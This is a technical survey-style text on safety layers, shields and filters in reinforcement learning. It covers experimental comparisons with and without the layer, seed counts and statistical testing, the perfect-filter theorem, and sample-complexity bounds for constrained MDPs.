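| 3D, replacement, predefined set | 23 | 89 | 55 | 93 |
| 3D, replacement, simulated backup | 27 | 79 | 44 | 92 |
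| 3D, projection, predefined set | 28 | 89 | 54 | 89 |
| 3D, projection, simulated backup | 26 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

Hamilton and colleagues concluded that the plain penalty was consistently among the best configurations. Its success rate never fell below 68%. Combining a layer with a penalty did at least as well in six of the eight rows but failed badly in the other two. PPO agents with corrected actions docked in at most 3% of runs, even with the layer on.

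The penalty also removed most of the layer's advantage in learning speed. Penalised agents trained with the predefined-set replacement layer learned at a similar rate to those trained without it, and reached similar levels of success.

The safety layer had no role in the baseline and penalty-only results, so within each task those columns repeat the same experiment four times. Yet in two dimensions, the baseline varied from 20% to 47% and the penalty-only arm from 68% to 93%. A difference of 20 points between two configurations could therefore be due to chance.

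Agents could also dock successfully even if they broke the speed limit during the approach. In two dimensions, agents trained with both the predefined-set projection layer and a penalty docked in 80% of runs when tested without the layer, but they broke a constraint on an average of 153 steps per run, compared with 1.2 for agents trained with only the penalty.

Finally, the penalty was 0.001 for an intervention but at least 0.1 for exceeding the speed limit. When the layer kept the craft below the limit, the agent therefore received a much smaller penalty, which may be why some penalised agents still came to rely on the layer. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

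SAC docked in at most about 11% of runs in any configuration. The researchers attribute this partly to the reward values, which had been chosen for PPO. They concluded that PPO benefits more from a safety layer than SAC does, but the docking results are weak evidence for this because SAC did not learn the task in any configuration.

### Training and testing with and without the layer

A layer can be on during training, during testing, during both or during neither. Testing all four combinations separates what the agent has learned from the help the layer gives it in the test. In 2D docking with PPO and the replacement layer that simulated its backup controller, the success rates were:

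| Training | Tested with the layer | Tested without the layer |
|---|---|---|
| No layer, no penalty | 73.4% | 26.6% |
| Layer, no penalty | 92.0% | 34.1% |
| Penalty, no layer | 91.0% | 92.7% |

The first two rows form the two-by-two design. Let P(i, j) be the success rate, where i is 1 if the agent trained with the layer and j is 1 if the test used it. A researcher who compared only "layer always on" with "layer always off" would report a gain of 65.4 percentage points. That gain has two parts:

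P(1,1) − P(0,0) = [P(0,1) − P(0,0)] + [P(1,1) − P(0,1)]

65.4 = 46.8 + 18.6

Switching the layer on after ordinary training adds 46.8 points, and training with it adds another 18.6. When neither agent is tested with the layer, training with it adds only 7.5 points, well within the variation between repeated baselines.

The same table helps to measure dependence on the layer. Hamilton and colleagues call an agent dependent if its performance drops significantly without the layer. Agents that trained with the layer lost 57.9 points, and those that trained without it lost 46.8, so training with the layer accounts for only 11.1 points of the drop. With the predefined-set projection layer, the losses were 72.5 and 23.9 points, so training with that layer accounts for 48.6 points.

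Dependence on the layer matters only if the agent will have to work without it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment so that the agent can learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. Oh and colleagues' claim about final performance is also about an agent that keeps its filter. The left column of the table applies to such systems, while the right column applies to a robot that cannot run the filter once it leaves the simulator.

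### When the shield comes off in Snake

Könighofer and colleagues also trained deep Q-learning agents, which had a full view of the game. Agents with a shield earned more reward during training than the agent without one. Some of them also lost 100 points for every action the shield blocked. The researchers then tested each agent for 1,000 games with a strict shield and 1,000 without any. For agents whose rewards encouraged them to cut off the other snake, the numbers of wins were:

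| Training | Wins with the shield | Wins without the shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 913 | 870 |
| Strict shield | 906 | 698 |
| Strict shield, penalty for blocked actions | 919 | 776 |
| Permissive shield, penalty for blocked actions | 925 | 741 |

With the shield on, all four agents performed about equally well, with differences small enough to be chance. With it off, the agent trained without a shield won most often. Much of the shielded agents' lead during training must therefore have come from the shield's protection, because the training curves compared them with an agent that had no shield.

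The penalty for blocked actions helped but did not close the gap. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that an agent may learn more easily from a collision than from a penalty for an action that could cause one several steps later.

The researchers also paused training every 10,000 steps to test the agents without a shield, and the agent trained without one again performed better. They did not test the unshielded agent with a shield added at these points, so the results don't show whether training with the shield produces a good shielded player in fewer steps.

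### Fast training with a filter in CBF-RL

Yang and colleagues compared four kinds of training on their navigation task, all with safe starting states. They measured success in 1,000 random environments:

| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no barrier penalty | Not reported | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Barrier penalty only | Not reported | 91.9% |
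| Filter and barrier penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

Both agents trained with a filter converged faster and avoided violations during training. But the filter-only agent lost 60 points without its filter and did worse than the plain agent, which had never had one. Because there is no result for the plain agent with the filter on, we can't tell how much of the 98.8% required training with the filter.

The barrier penalty alone accounts for most of the success. Adding the filter raised success by only 0.8 percentage points, or eight environments in 1,000. The gap grew to 4.1 points when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion (91.7% with the filter, 87.6% without). The filter may still have saved training steps, but the filtered agents' faster learning curves reflect the filter's direct help as well as what the agents learned, as in Snake.

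Gadipudi and colleagues found a more severe failure with teams of three robots. SAC agents trained with a filter collided in 98.3% of episodes when tested without it, although all of them reached their goals. The researchers say this happened because the filter kept agents from seeing the consequences of the unsafe actions they proposed and kept near-collision states out of the training data.

Their ablation supports both explanations. An algorithm that learned only from executed actions reduced collisions to 8.0% of episodes. But with 16 robots, collisions occurred in every episode because the training data contained no such crowded situations. When the algorithm also imitated the filter's responses in artificial near-collision states, there were no collisions in the three-robot setting, and the rate with 16 robots fell to 7.0%. The ablation did not include a SAC agent trained without the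 filter, so it does not show how much of the 98.3% the filter caused.

They also tested the combined CBF-RL method. Under this method, robots with momentum collided in at most 4% of episodes with one robot but in 23% to 67% of episodes with three. They had rebuilt the method on SAC, whereas Yang and colleagues used PPO, so the change of algorithm may partly explain the failure.

### What each comparison can establish

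The table assumes that the arms have the same starting states, rules for ending episodes and opportunity for tuning.

| Comparison | Claim it can support | Claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Layer always on against layer always off | The agent and layer together outperform a plain agent | The agent itself learned more |
| Both arms tested with the layer | Training with the layer improves a system that will keep it | The agent can work without the layer |
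| Both arms tested without the layer | Training with the layer produces a better independent policy | The layer is unhelpful in a system that keeps it |
| Full two-by-two design | Training and testing with the layer have separate, measurable effects | A penalty could not have achieved the same result |
| Two-by-two design plus a penalty-only arm | Blocking actions adds something to penalising violations | The benefit is independent of the knowledge built into the layer |

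A claim about sample efficiency needs these comparisons throughout training, because arms that end with the same performance may have taken very different numbers of steps to reach it. The experimenter has to pause training at regular intervals and test every arm with the layer on and off. Hamilton and colleagues did this in simulation. On a physical robot, testing without the layer could cause the damage it is meant to prevent.

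## How many runs a comparison needs

Two arms can have the same starting states, tuning and built-in knowledge, and one may still learn faster by chance. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two curves looked like the work of different algorithms, and a statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0016. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there is no true difference.)

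The seed controls the random numbers that set the neural network's starting weights, the agent's exploratory actions and the chance events in the environment. Small differences between runs can grow because the agent produces its own training data. A drone agent that happens to complete a delivery on its tenth flight has a reward to learn from, while another may fly a thousand times without completing one. Bista also lists the graphics processor's calculations as a source of randomness, so fixing the seed does not remove all the variation.

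A safety layer can also change how much results vary between runs. It might prevent the early crashes that ruin some runs, or add randomness if it draws replacement actions at random.

### What a shaded band shows

Researchers usually plot the average learning curve with a shaded band around it, which may show any of three quantities. For n runs with results x₁ to xₙ and average x̄, they are:

- standard deviation: s = √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) ]
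- standard error: s / √n
- 95% confidence interval: x̄ ± t · s / √n

The multiplier t is 4.30 for three runs, 2.78 for five and close to 1.96 for a large number. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true average.

Suppose agents need 100,000 steps on average to reach a threshold, with a standard deviation of 30,000. The bands would be:

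| Band | 5 runs | 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | ±30,000 | ±30,000 |
| Standard error | ±13,400 | ±5,500 |
| 95% confidence interval | ±37,200 | ±11,200 |

The standard deviation describes how much individual runs differ, so it does not shrink as the number of runs grows. The standard error and the confidence interval describe how precisely the experimenter knows the average. Patterson and colleagues advise against reporting standard errors, which amount to confidence intervals at a low confidence level. With five runs, a band of one standard error on either side of the measured average contains the true average only about 63% of the time.

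A few runs can also agree by luck. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method with 20 seeds on eight tasks. On average, the 95% interval for a final score was ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. But on two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to score alike.

Rare failures are especially easy to miss. When Patterson and colleagues trained a deep Q-learning agent to cross a simple map with puddles, about 5% of runs ended very badly. The chance that ten runs include no such failure is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so an experimenter with ten runs would usually overestimate the average and report too narrow an interval. About 30 runs were enough to estimate the average accurately.

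### Resampling, trimming and profiles

The formula for the confidence interval assumes that results roughly follow a bell curve. A bootstrap confidence interval avoids this assumption by using the observed runs to represent all possible runs. With ten runs, a program draws ten results at random from the ten observed, allowing repeats, and calculates their average. It repeats this thousands of times, and the interval spans the middle 95% of the averages.

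The bootstrap resamples the original runs, so it cannot supply outcomes that never occurred in them. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of a single algorithm and tested them for a difference. A test at the usual 5% level should find a false difference 5% of the time. With five runs per group, the bootstrap found one about 10% of the time. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, found one only slightly more than 5% of the time. They recommend at least 20 runs for the bootstrap.

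Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, got good bootstrap intervals from ten runs per task, but they pooled 26 Atari games. Their stratified bootstrap resamples the runs within each game separately, then calculates one score across all the games. A study of a safety layer on a single task does not have the advantage of pooling across tasks.

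They also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. It varies less than the median and is less sensitive to extreme runs than the ordinary mean. Suppose eight drone agents finish with returns of 20, 30, 196, 198, 202, 204, 208 and 210. The mean is 158.5, but the interquartile mean is 200.

The interquartile mean's robustness can hide the benefit of a safety layer. If the layer mainly improves the two agents that would otherwise finish at 20 and 30, the interquartile mean barely changes. Patterson and colleagues similarly argue that the interquartile mean is most useful across many environments, where a few very easy or impossible ones would distort the average.

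A performance profile keeps the failures visible by plotting the share of runs with a score above each level τ. For M tasks with N runs each, it is

F(τ) = (1 / MN) Σ 1[ score > τ ]

where the sum covers every run on every task. For the eight drone agents, F(100) is 75%, so the profile shows that a quarter of the runs failed. If the profiles of two arms cross, one arm has more runs above a modest score and the other has more above a high one.

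### A 25% slowdown with five seeds

Suppose the steps to a threshold vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 30% of their mean, both with and without a safety layer. With n seeds per arm, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

0.30 × √(2/n)

With five seeds per group, the standard error of the difference is 19% of the mean. The multiplier t is 2.31, so the 95% interval extends 44 percentage points to either side. If the agents with the layer took 25% more steps on average, the interval would run from 19% fewer to 69% more, so we could not tell whether the layer slowed learning or sped it up.

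To plan a better experiment, the researcher decides on the smallest slowdown worth detecting, Δ, and the chance of detecting it, called the power. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the standard approximation is

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² s² / Δ²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With s = 0.30 and Δ = 0.25, n is 22.6, so the researcher needs 23 seeds per arm. With five seeds per arm, the power is about 20%.

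This calculation assumes that runs are independent, results are roughly normally distributed, the standard deviation is known, and every run reaches the threshold. It also assumes that the safety layer doesn't change the standard deviation. If the slower arm's standard deviation grows in proportion to its mean, the requirement rises to 29 seeds per arm.

Halving the effect to be detected quadruples the number of seeds needed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning in the later training of AI models, applies the same formula to scores with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Detecting a gain of 5 points requires 16 seeds per arm, and detecting a gain of 2 points requires 99, which is more than almost anyone runs.

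Large effects need far fewer runs. In the quadrotor study, which used five seeds, the agent with the filter reached a return of 200 in 60% fewer steps than the plain baseline and 44% fewer than the fastest penalised baseline. If the spread in both arms was 30% of the baseline's mean, the 60% saving would be clearly significant and the 44% saving borderline. The true spread was probably larger for the plain baseline, because its learning curve was nearly flat at that return.

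### Estimating the spread and pairing the seeds

The spread is usually unknown, so the researcher has to estimate it from earlier results or a pilot study. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about ten seeds, but Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20, because small samples tend to underestimate the spread. In one of their examples, an unlucky five-run pilot would lead a researcher to plan for seven seeds per arm when 17 were needed.

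Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. The experimenter gives run i in both arms the same seed and analyses the difference within each pair. If the paired results have a correlation of ρ, pairing multiplies the number of seeds needed per arm by 1 − ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 would reduce 23 seeds per arm to about 12.

Patterson and colleagues recommend separate random number generators for the agent and the environment. With a shared generator, one extra random draw by the agent changes every later random event in the environment. A safety layer that replaces actions at random could add such draws. Even with separate generators, the two drones fly different paths after the first intervention, so the correlation between their results may be low, and the pilot should measure it.

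### Why "no significant difference" does not mean free

With five seeds per arm, most experiments would fail to detect a true 25% slowdown. A researcher could then correctly report "no significant difference", but that result would not be evidence that the layer doesn't slow learning.

Hamilton and colleagues found that penalised agents learned at a similar rate with and without one of the safety layers, based on ten agents per configuration. If the spread was 30%, the 95% interval on that difference would extend 28% to either side, so a slowdown of a quarter could easily look like a similar rate.

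In an equivalence test, the researcher has to show that any difference is small. Before the experiment, the researcher sets a margin, such as 25%, below which a difference would not matter in practice. The test assumes that the true difference is at least that large unless the data provide strong enough evidence against it.

The usual method is two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One has to reject a slowdown of 25% or more, and the other a speed-up of 25% or more. Both tests reject exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the 25% margin. In the worked example, five seeds give an interval that extends 35% to either side of the estimated difference, so the arms would fail the test even if their averages were identical.

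Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, give a formula for the number of runs when the two methods are truly equal. For 80% power and a margin δ, it is

n = 2 (1.64 + 1.28)² s² / δ²

With a standard deviation of 30%, the two kinds of test need these numbers of seeds per arm:

| Slowdown or margin | To detect a slowdown this large | To show that any difference is smaller |
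|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 7 |
| 25% | 23 | 25 |
| 10% | 142 | 155 |

A designer who would welcome faster learning needs to rule out only a slowdown and can use a non-inferiority test. With a 25% margin, this test needs about 18 seeds per arm.

Knopov and Shvai applied their method to an earlier comparison of two ways to train image models. The two training methods' scores differed by less than 0.006, within the margin of 0.01, but each had only two runs. With so few runs, the experiment had about a 3% chance of demonstrating equivalence, and 80% power would have required 12 runs per method. The figure of 12 was itself very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 4 to 3,542, because two runs give a poor estimate of the spread in scores. Knopov and Shvai suggest planning with a cautious upper estimate of the spread.

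The margin should reflect practical limits, such as how many extra flying hours an operator would accept. If the researcher sets it after seeing the interval, almost any result can pass.

### Runs that never reach the threshold

The calculations so far need the number of steps each run took to reach the threshold. Survival analysis, developed for data such as patients' survival times, can also use runs that stopped before reaching it. Its basic tool is the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share of runs still below the threshold after t steps. *Too much information* (2022), for example, uses this estimate for the running times of logic solvers.

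At each step count tᵢ where a run reaches the threshold, let nᵢ be the number of runs still under observation and dᵢ the number that reach the threshold there. The estimate is

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁)(1 − d₂/n₂) …

with one factor for each such point up to t.

In the earlier example, three of five agents reached the threshold, after 300,000, 400,000 and 500,000 steps. Suppose a computer fault had stopped one of the other two at 350,000. The estimate S(t) falls to 4/5 = 0.8 at 300,000 steps. The stopped run is no longer counted after 350,000, so the next factors are 2/3 and 1/2, and S(t) falls to 0.53 at 400,000 steps and 0.27 at 500,000. The estimated median is therefore 500,000 steps.

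The method works only if the reason for stopping a run was unrelated to the agent's chance of learning the task. If a researcher stops runs because they look hopeless, the learning algorithm will seem faster than it is.

A log-rank test checks whether the survival curves of two arms differ by more than chance would explain. The share of successful runs also needs a confidence interval. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses the Wilson interval, which remains informative when every run succeeds. The 95% interval is 92.9% to 100% for 50 successes in 50 runs but 57% to 100% for five in five, so five successful runs are weak evidence that a layer prevents failures.

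*SafeExplorer* (2026), a study of simulated robots with a recovery controller, shows how to report such results. It counts a robot's falls in training before the robot first reaches a reward threshold, and lists the number of seeds that reached the threshold beside each average. Because the averages cover only those seeds, the study also gives a lower bound that includes every seed.

### Choices made after seeing the results

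A researcher who tries several thresholds and reports the one with the largest gap is more likely to report a difference that arose by chance. Even if the rule for setting the threshold is fixed in advance, the threshold may depend on the data. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models* (2025) sets it at 90% of the best performance found across the runs, so one lucky run can raise the threshold for all the others. A bootstrap can include that uncertainty if it recalculates the threshold for every resample.

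Some papers use several thresholds. *RL-IF* (2026) averages the number of steps needed to reach 90%, 95% and 100% of a target, and reports that this gives slightly more stable estimates than a single threshold. *SafeExplorer* plots its results over the whole range of thresholds.

Testing many environments creates the same problem. If a layer has no effect in any of ten environments, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, giving 0.5% here. Detecting the 25% slowdown in a given environment would then take 39 seeds per arm instead of 23. Naming one main environment or one combined score in advance avoids the need for these extra seeds.

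Tuning can produce an apparent speed-up even when both arms are tuned with equal effort. Suppose a researcher tries ten equally good settings, with five seeds each and a standard deviation of 30%. The best of the ten will appear about 21% faster than the true average. Patterson and colleagues recommend choosing the settings first and then measuring performance on new seeds, which removes this bias from the estimate for the chosen settings.

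Experimenters can also tune the random seed. Henderson and colleagues found published results that averaged only the best of several runs, and *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) mentions code that searched for the best seed. If an experimenter picks the best seeds only for the agents with a safety layer, the layer can appear to speed up learning when it has no effect.

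## What theory says about the best policy and the number of samples

An experiment tests one layer on a few tasks, even if it uses many seeds, while a proof can cover a whole class of tasks. The proofs discussed here address whether a safety layer lowers the best return an agent can eventually reach, and how many samples the agent needs to get close to that return. These questions are separate because a layer could slow training without changing the best policy, or speed up training but make the best policy unreachable.

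Oh and colleagues settle the question of the best policy when the safety layer is ideal. The closest results on the number of samples are for agents that have to learn from data which policies satisfy a constraint.

### The perfect filter theorem

Oh and colleagues begin with Ω*, the set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever. Ω* is the largest set that contains no failure state and is controlled-invariant, meaning that in every state of the set the agent has an action that is certain to keep it inside the set. A drone that is already climbing too fast to stop below its ceiling is outside Ω*. From any state outside Ω*, every fixed policy has some chance of eventually failing.

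An action is safe in a state s if every possible next state lies in Ω*. A perfect filter φ turns each proposed action a into an executed action φ(s, a) and meets two conditions throughout Ω*:

- φ(s, a) is always safe.
- If a is already safe, φ(s, a) = a.

A perfect filter is thus as permissive as a layer can be without allowing failures. The conditions don't specify which safe action replaces an unsafe one, so the filter may switch to a backup or choose the nearest safe action.

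In the filtered environment, the agent proposes a, the next state follows from φ(s, a), and the reward is r(s, φ(s, a)). The agent records its proposals with these outcomes, so its records are correct for the filtered environment.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) had already described how a shield that removes unsafe actions turns one decision process into another. Each state of the new process combines an original state with the shield's memory. For example, a shield that enforces "no more than three consecutive steps above 45 metres" has to keep a count from 0 to 3, which can multiply the number of states by up to four.

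The theorem of Oh and colleagues assumes that every training episode starts in Ω*, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. It has three parts:

1. The agent never leaves Ω* during training, whatever learning algorithm it uses.
2. An algorithm that provably converges in ordinary environments of this kind also converges in the filtered one.
3. If a policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment, then the same policy, run through the same filter, is within ε of the best return that any always-safe policy can achieve in the original environment.

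The first part follows from the definition of the filter. The second holds because the filtered environment is also a Markov decision process, so an existing convergence proof applies with the new transitions and rewards.

The proof of the third part compares two versions of the Bellman equation, which defines the best achievable value of each state:

V(s) = max { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }

In the original environment with its hard constraint, the maximum is taken over the safe actions only. In the filtered environment, it is taken over all proposals, with φ(s, a) in place of a. Both maxima cover the same executed actions, because the filter never executes an unsafe action and the agent can obtain any safe action by proposing it. At 48 metres, for example, proposing +3, +4 or +5 has the same effect as proposing +2. The two equations are therefore identical, and with γ below 1 the equation has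 only one bounded solution.

*Turning Safety into Competence* uses a shorter argument to extend the result to two-player games. For a single agent, the argument is by contradiction. If some safe policy beat the best policy in the filtered environment, the agent could propose that safe policy's actions there. The filter would leave them unchanged, so the agent would earn the same higher return in the filtered environment, contradicting the assumption that its best policy earned less. In a game, the guarantee holds only against opponents who also take only safe actions.

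### When the filter is not perfect

A filter that is too cautious blocks some safe actions, so the agent can do no better than the best policy the filter permits. If a 40-metre ceiling forces the drone onto a detour that earns 80 instead of 90, the agent loses 10 points however long it trains. The loss is zero if the best policy never needs a blocked action, so it depends on which safe actions the filter blocks as well as how many.

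If a filter is too lenient, the agent can fail during training. It may also learn to fail, because the filtered environment still includes the unsafe actions that the filter misses, and the best policy there will use them if they increase the total reward.

A safety layer that updates during training violates another assumption, that the environment is fixed. The layer may turn the same proposed action into a different executed action later in training, so a convergence proof for fixed environments does not apply.

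Unlimited disturbances are a problem even for an exact filter, because a safe action has to keep the drone in Ω* in every possible wind. If the model allows arbitrarily strong gusts, however rare, there may be no safe action anywhere, which would leave Ω* empty. The theorem is therefore suited to disturbances with a known limit.

The convergence result also depends on existing convergence proofs for the learning algorithm. Oh and colleagues cite proofs for Q-learning with a table of values, for one family of actor-critic methods, and for an idealised procedure on which SAC is based. The conditions of these proofs, such as that the agent keeps trying all the relevant actions, must also hold in the filtered environment. A SAC agent with neural networks generally has no convergence guarantee to carry over to that environment.

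Finally, the theorem describes the limit of training and doesn't give a rate. It would hold whether a perfect filter made learning ten times slower or ten times faster. Oh and colleagues say that the rate of convergence is "beyond the scope" of their work.

### Circle and Goal

They did measure learning curves for a simulated two-wheeled car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point inside a square wall while avoiding four pillars. In the Circle task, also inside a square wall, it received more reward for driving fast and close to the edge of a circle. Hitting a pillar or crossing a wall counted as a violation.

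Calculating Ω* exactly is impractical for a car with 40 or more sensor readings, so the researchers trained a fallback policy and a neural network that estimates how safe a state is. From these they built two approximate filters. The value-based filter overrode the agent when the estimated safety was too low. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy and allowed the action only if the car could safely come almost to a stop. A stationary car is safe in these tasks because the walls and pillars do not move.

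They trained SAC agents with each filter and without one, using five seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. They also trained agents with constrained policy optimization (CPO), a method for problems with a cost budget.

On Circle, the agents with the rollout-based filter learned substantially faster than all the others, including those with the value-based filter, and finished with a higher return. On Goal, the two filters led to almost the same return, and filtering affected the speed of learning much less. The rollout-based filter prevented every violation in both tasks, while the value-based filter only reduced their number.

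Oh and colleagues suggest that the tasks differ in how strongly the reward encourages dangerous behaviour. On Circle, an agent that tries to drive faster is more likely to hit the wall, so blocking those attempts leaves more data about safe, productive driving. On Goal, the shortest path often avoids the obstacles anyway, so there is less unsafe exploration to prevent. With only two tasks, this explanation remains a hypothesis.

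The experiment also differs from the fair comparison described earlier. The unfiltered SAC agents' episodes ended at the first violation, which can help or slow learning. This rule may account for part of the gap on Circle, where the reward pulls the car towards the wall. No agents trained without a filter and then used one in the tests, so the higher curve combines what the agents learned with the filter's direct help. The researchers tried several thresholds for the value-based filter and kept the one with the best returns and fewest violations, while the unfiltered agents had no such setting to tune.

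CPO needed far more steps than any of the SAC agents, but this is weak evidence about filtering because CPO is an on-policy method and its networks had 64 neurons per layer, compared with 256 for SAC.

The learning curves also leave out the steps used to train the filter's safety policy. That training took 2 million steps, 13 times the whole training budget for Circle and 20 times the budget for Goal. A filter can serve several tasks if the car's dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same. But plain SAC converged on Circle within 150,000 steps, so the filter could save at most that many steps on a task like Circle. It would need at least 14 such tasks to save as many steps as its own training took.

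The rollout-based filter also simulated up to about 100 steps for every step the agent took, or up to 15 million over a Circle run. With a physical car, those steps would require computing time instead of driving. In a study run entirely in simulation, though, they are the same kind of step as those on the horizontal axis.

### The price of a strict constraint

A perfect filter turns a constrained problem into an ordinary one because its designer has supplied the set of safe states. Without that set, an agent has to learn from data which policies satisfy the constraint. Theorists measure the data required with a sample bound, the number of samples an algorithm needs to find, with high probability, a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best.

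For a problem without constraints, with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the bound is about SAH³/ε² episodes, where ε is the permitted error. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026), a survey of such results, describes this rate as minimax. This means that, up to constant and logarithmic factors, the best algorithms need no more episodes than this on any problem in the class, and no algorithm can use fewer on the hardest ones. Halving ε quadruples the bound.

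Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked out what a constraint on expected cost adds. They assumed a generative model, which is a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action on request, so the agent does not have to explore. They considered two requirements:

- Under relaxed feasibility, the finished policy may exceed the cost budget by up to ε. The bound is SA / ((1−γ)³ε²), the same as without a constraint.
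- Under strict feasibility, the finished policy must stay within the budget. The bound rises to SA / ((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²), and they proved that no algorithm can do substantially better on the hardest problems.

The new quantity ζ is the Slater constant, or slack. For a cost budget d, it is

ζ = d − (lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve)

Dividing the strict bound by the relaxed one gives 1 / ((1−γ)ζ)². If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total is at most 1/(1−γ), so (1−γ)ζ is the slack as a fraction of the largest possible cost:

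| Slack as a fraction of the largest possible cost | Strict bound divided by relaxed bound |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 400 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 |

A slack of 0.1 therefore multiplies the bound by 100, but only in these units. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible total cost is 100. A slack of 0.1 on that scale is a thousandth of the maximum, so it multiplies the bound by a million.

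When the slack is small, even a small error in estimating costs can noticeably reduce reward, as the drone example shows. Suppose the budget allows an average of one step above the ceiling per flight. A fast route earns 100 points and has an average cost of exactly 1. A cautious route earns nothing and has an average cost of 0.9, so the slack is 0.1. The agent can estimate costs only to within 0.01, so it aims for an average of 0.99 to be sure of meeting the budget. To do that, it has to take the cautious route on one flight in ten, which loses 10 points per flight on average.

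If the cautious route had an average cost of 0.5, the slack would be 0.5. The agent would need that route on only one flight in 50 and would lose 2 points. With a slack of 0.1, the agent would have to estimate costs to within 0.002 to limit the loss to 2 points. Reducing the error by a factor of five requires 25 times as many samples. Under relaxed feasibility, the agent could take the fast route, because a small excess cost would be allowed.

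Later work found the same pattern in other settings. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, removed the generative model, so their agent has to collect its own data episode by episode. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, kept the generative model but considered the average reward over unlimited time. Their bound includes a quantity K, which reflects how long the starting state's influence lasts.

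| Setting | Relaxed feasibility | Strict feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted, generative model (Vaswani and colleagues) | SA / ((1−γ)³ε²) samples | SA / ((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²) samples |
| Episodes of H steps, own data (Liu and colleagues) | SAH³ / ε² episodes | SAH⁵ / (ε²ζ²) episodes |
| Long-run average, generative model (Wei and colleagues) | SAK / ε² samples | SAK / (ε²ζ²) samples |

In all three settings, a relaxed constraint adds nothing to the rate. In the average-reward case, costs per step lie between 0 and 1, so a slack of 0.1 gives a factor of 100 without conversion.

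With several constraints, the relevant slack is the margin that a single policy can keep on all of them at once, as *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) defines it. A drone might be able to stay far below its altitude ceiling or far within its battery limit, but if the low route is also the long one, it may be unable to keep a large margin on both. Adding a constraint can therefore reduce the slack even if the constraint looks generous by itself.

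Many of the samples can go toward finding any safe policy. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) considers problems in which every reward is zero, so every safe policy is optimal. In the worst case, an algorithm that returns an exactly safe policy with probability at least 2/3 still needs on the order of SA / ((1−γ)ρ²) samples, where ρ is a margin similar to the slack.

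### Why a hard constraint has no slack

The strict bounds do not cover hard constraints. A hard constraint sets the cost budget to zero, and no policy can have an expected cost below zero, so the slack is zero and the strict bound is infinite.

This makes sense, because no finite number of flights can show that an accident has a probability of exactly zero. If the risk were one in 10,000 per flight, a drone would still have a 37% chance of completing 10,000 flights without an accident. A guarantee of perfect safety has to come from other knowledge, such as a model of how the drone moves and a limit on the wind.

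Once a perfect filter supplies that knowledge, the agent faces an unconstrained problem, and the ordinary bound applies with S counting only the states in Ω*. If half the original states lie outside Ω*, the bound is halved. An action mask can also reduce A, but if the filter replaces or projects actions instead, the agent still has the same number of proposals to try. A perfect filter without its own memory can therefore only reduce the worst-case bound on the number of samples, not counting the data or effort needed to build the filter.

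### Exploring within a budget

The bounds for strict feasibility apply to the finished policy. During learning, Liu and colleagues' agent uses low estimates of uncertain costs so that it will try policies it has little data on, and some of these exceed the budget.

In *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) require every exploration policy to meet the budget too. In reward-free learning, the agent first explores without any reward and must then be able to compute a good policy for any reward it is given. It therefore has to learn about the whole environment, including parts that would not matter for a single task.

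Huang and colleagues consider safe exploration impossible for an agent that starts with no information. They assume that it already has a safe baseline policy, with an expected cost at least κ below the budget. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It runs the baseline policy and uses the data to build a model of the environment.
2. Once the model predicts the baseline's cost accurately enough, the algorithm considers all policies whose predicted cost, plus an allowance for error, is within the budget.
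3. It runs whichever of these policies has the most uncertain outcome and updates the model.
4. It stops when the remaining uncertainty is small enough.

Without a constraint, the algorithm needs about HS²A/ε² episodes. With safe exploration, the bound becomes

(HS²A / Δ²) × (1/ε² + 1/κ²)

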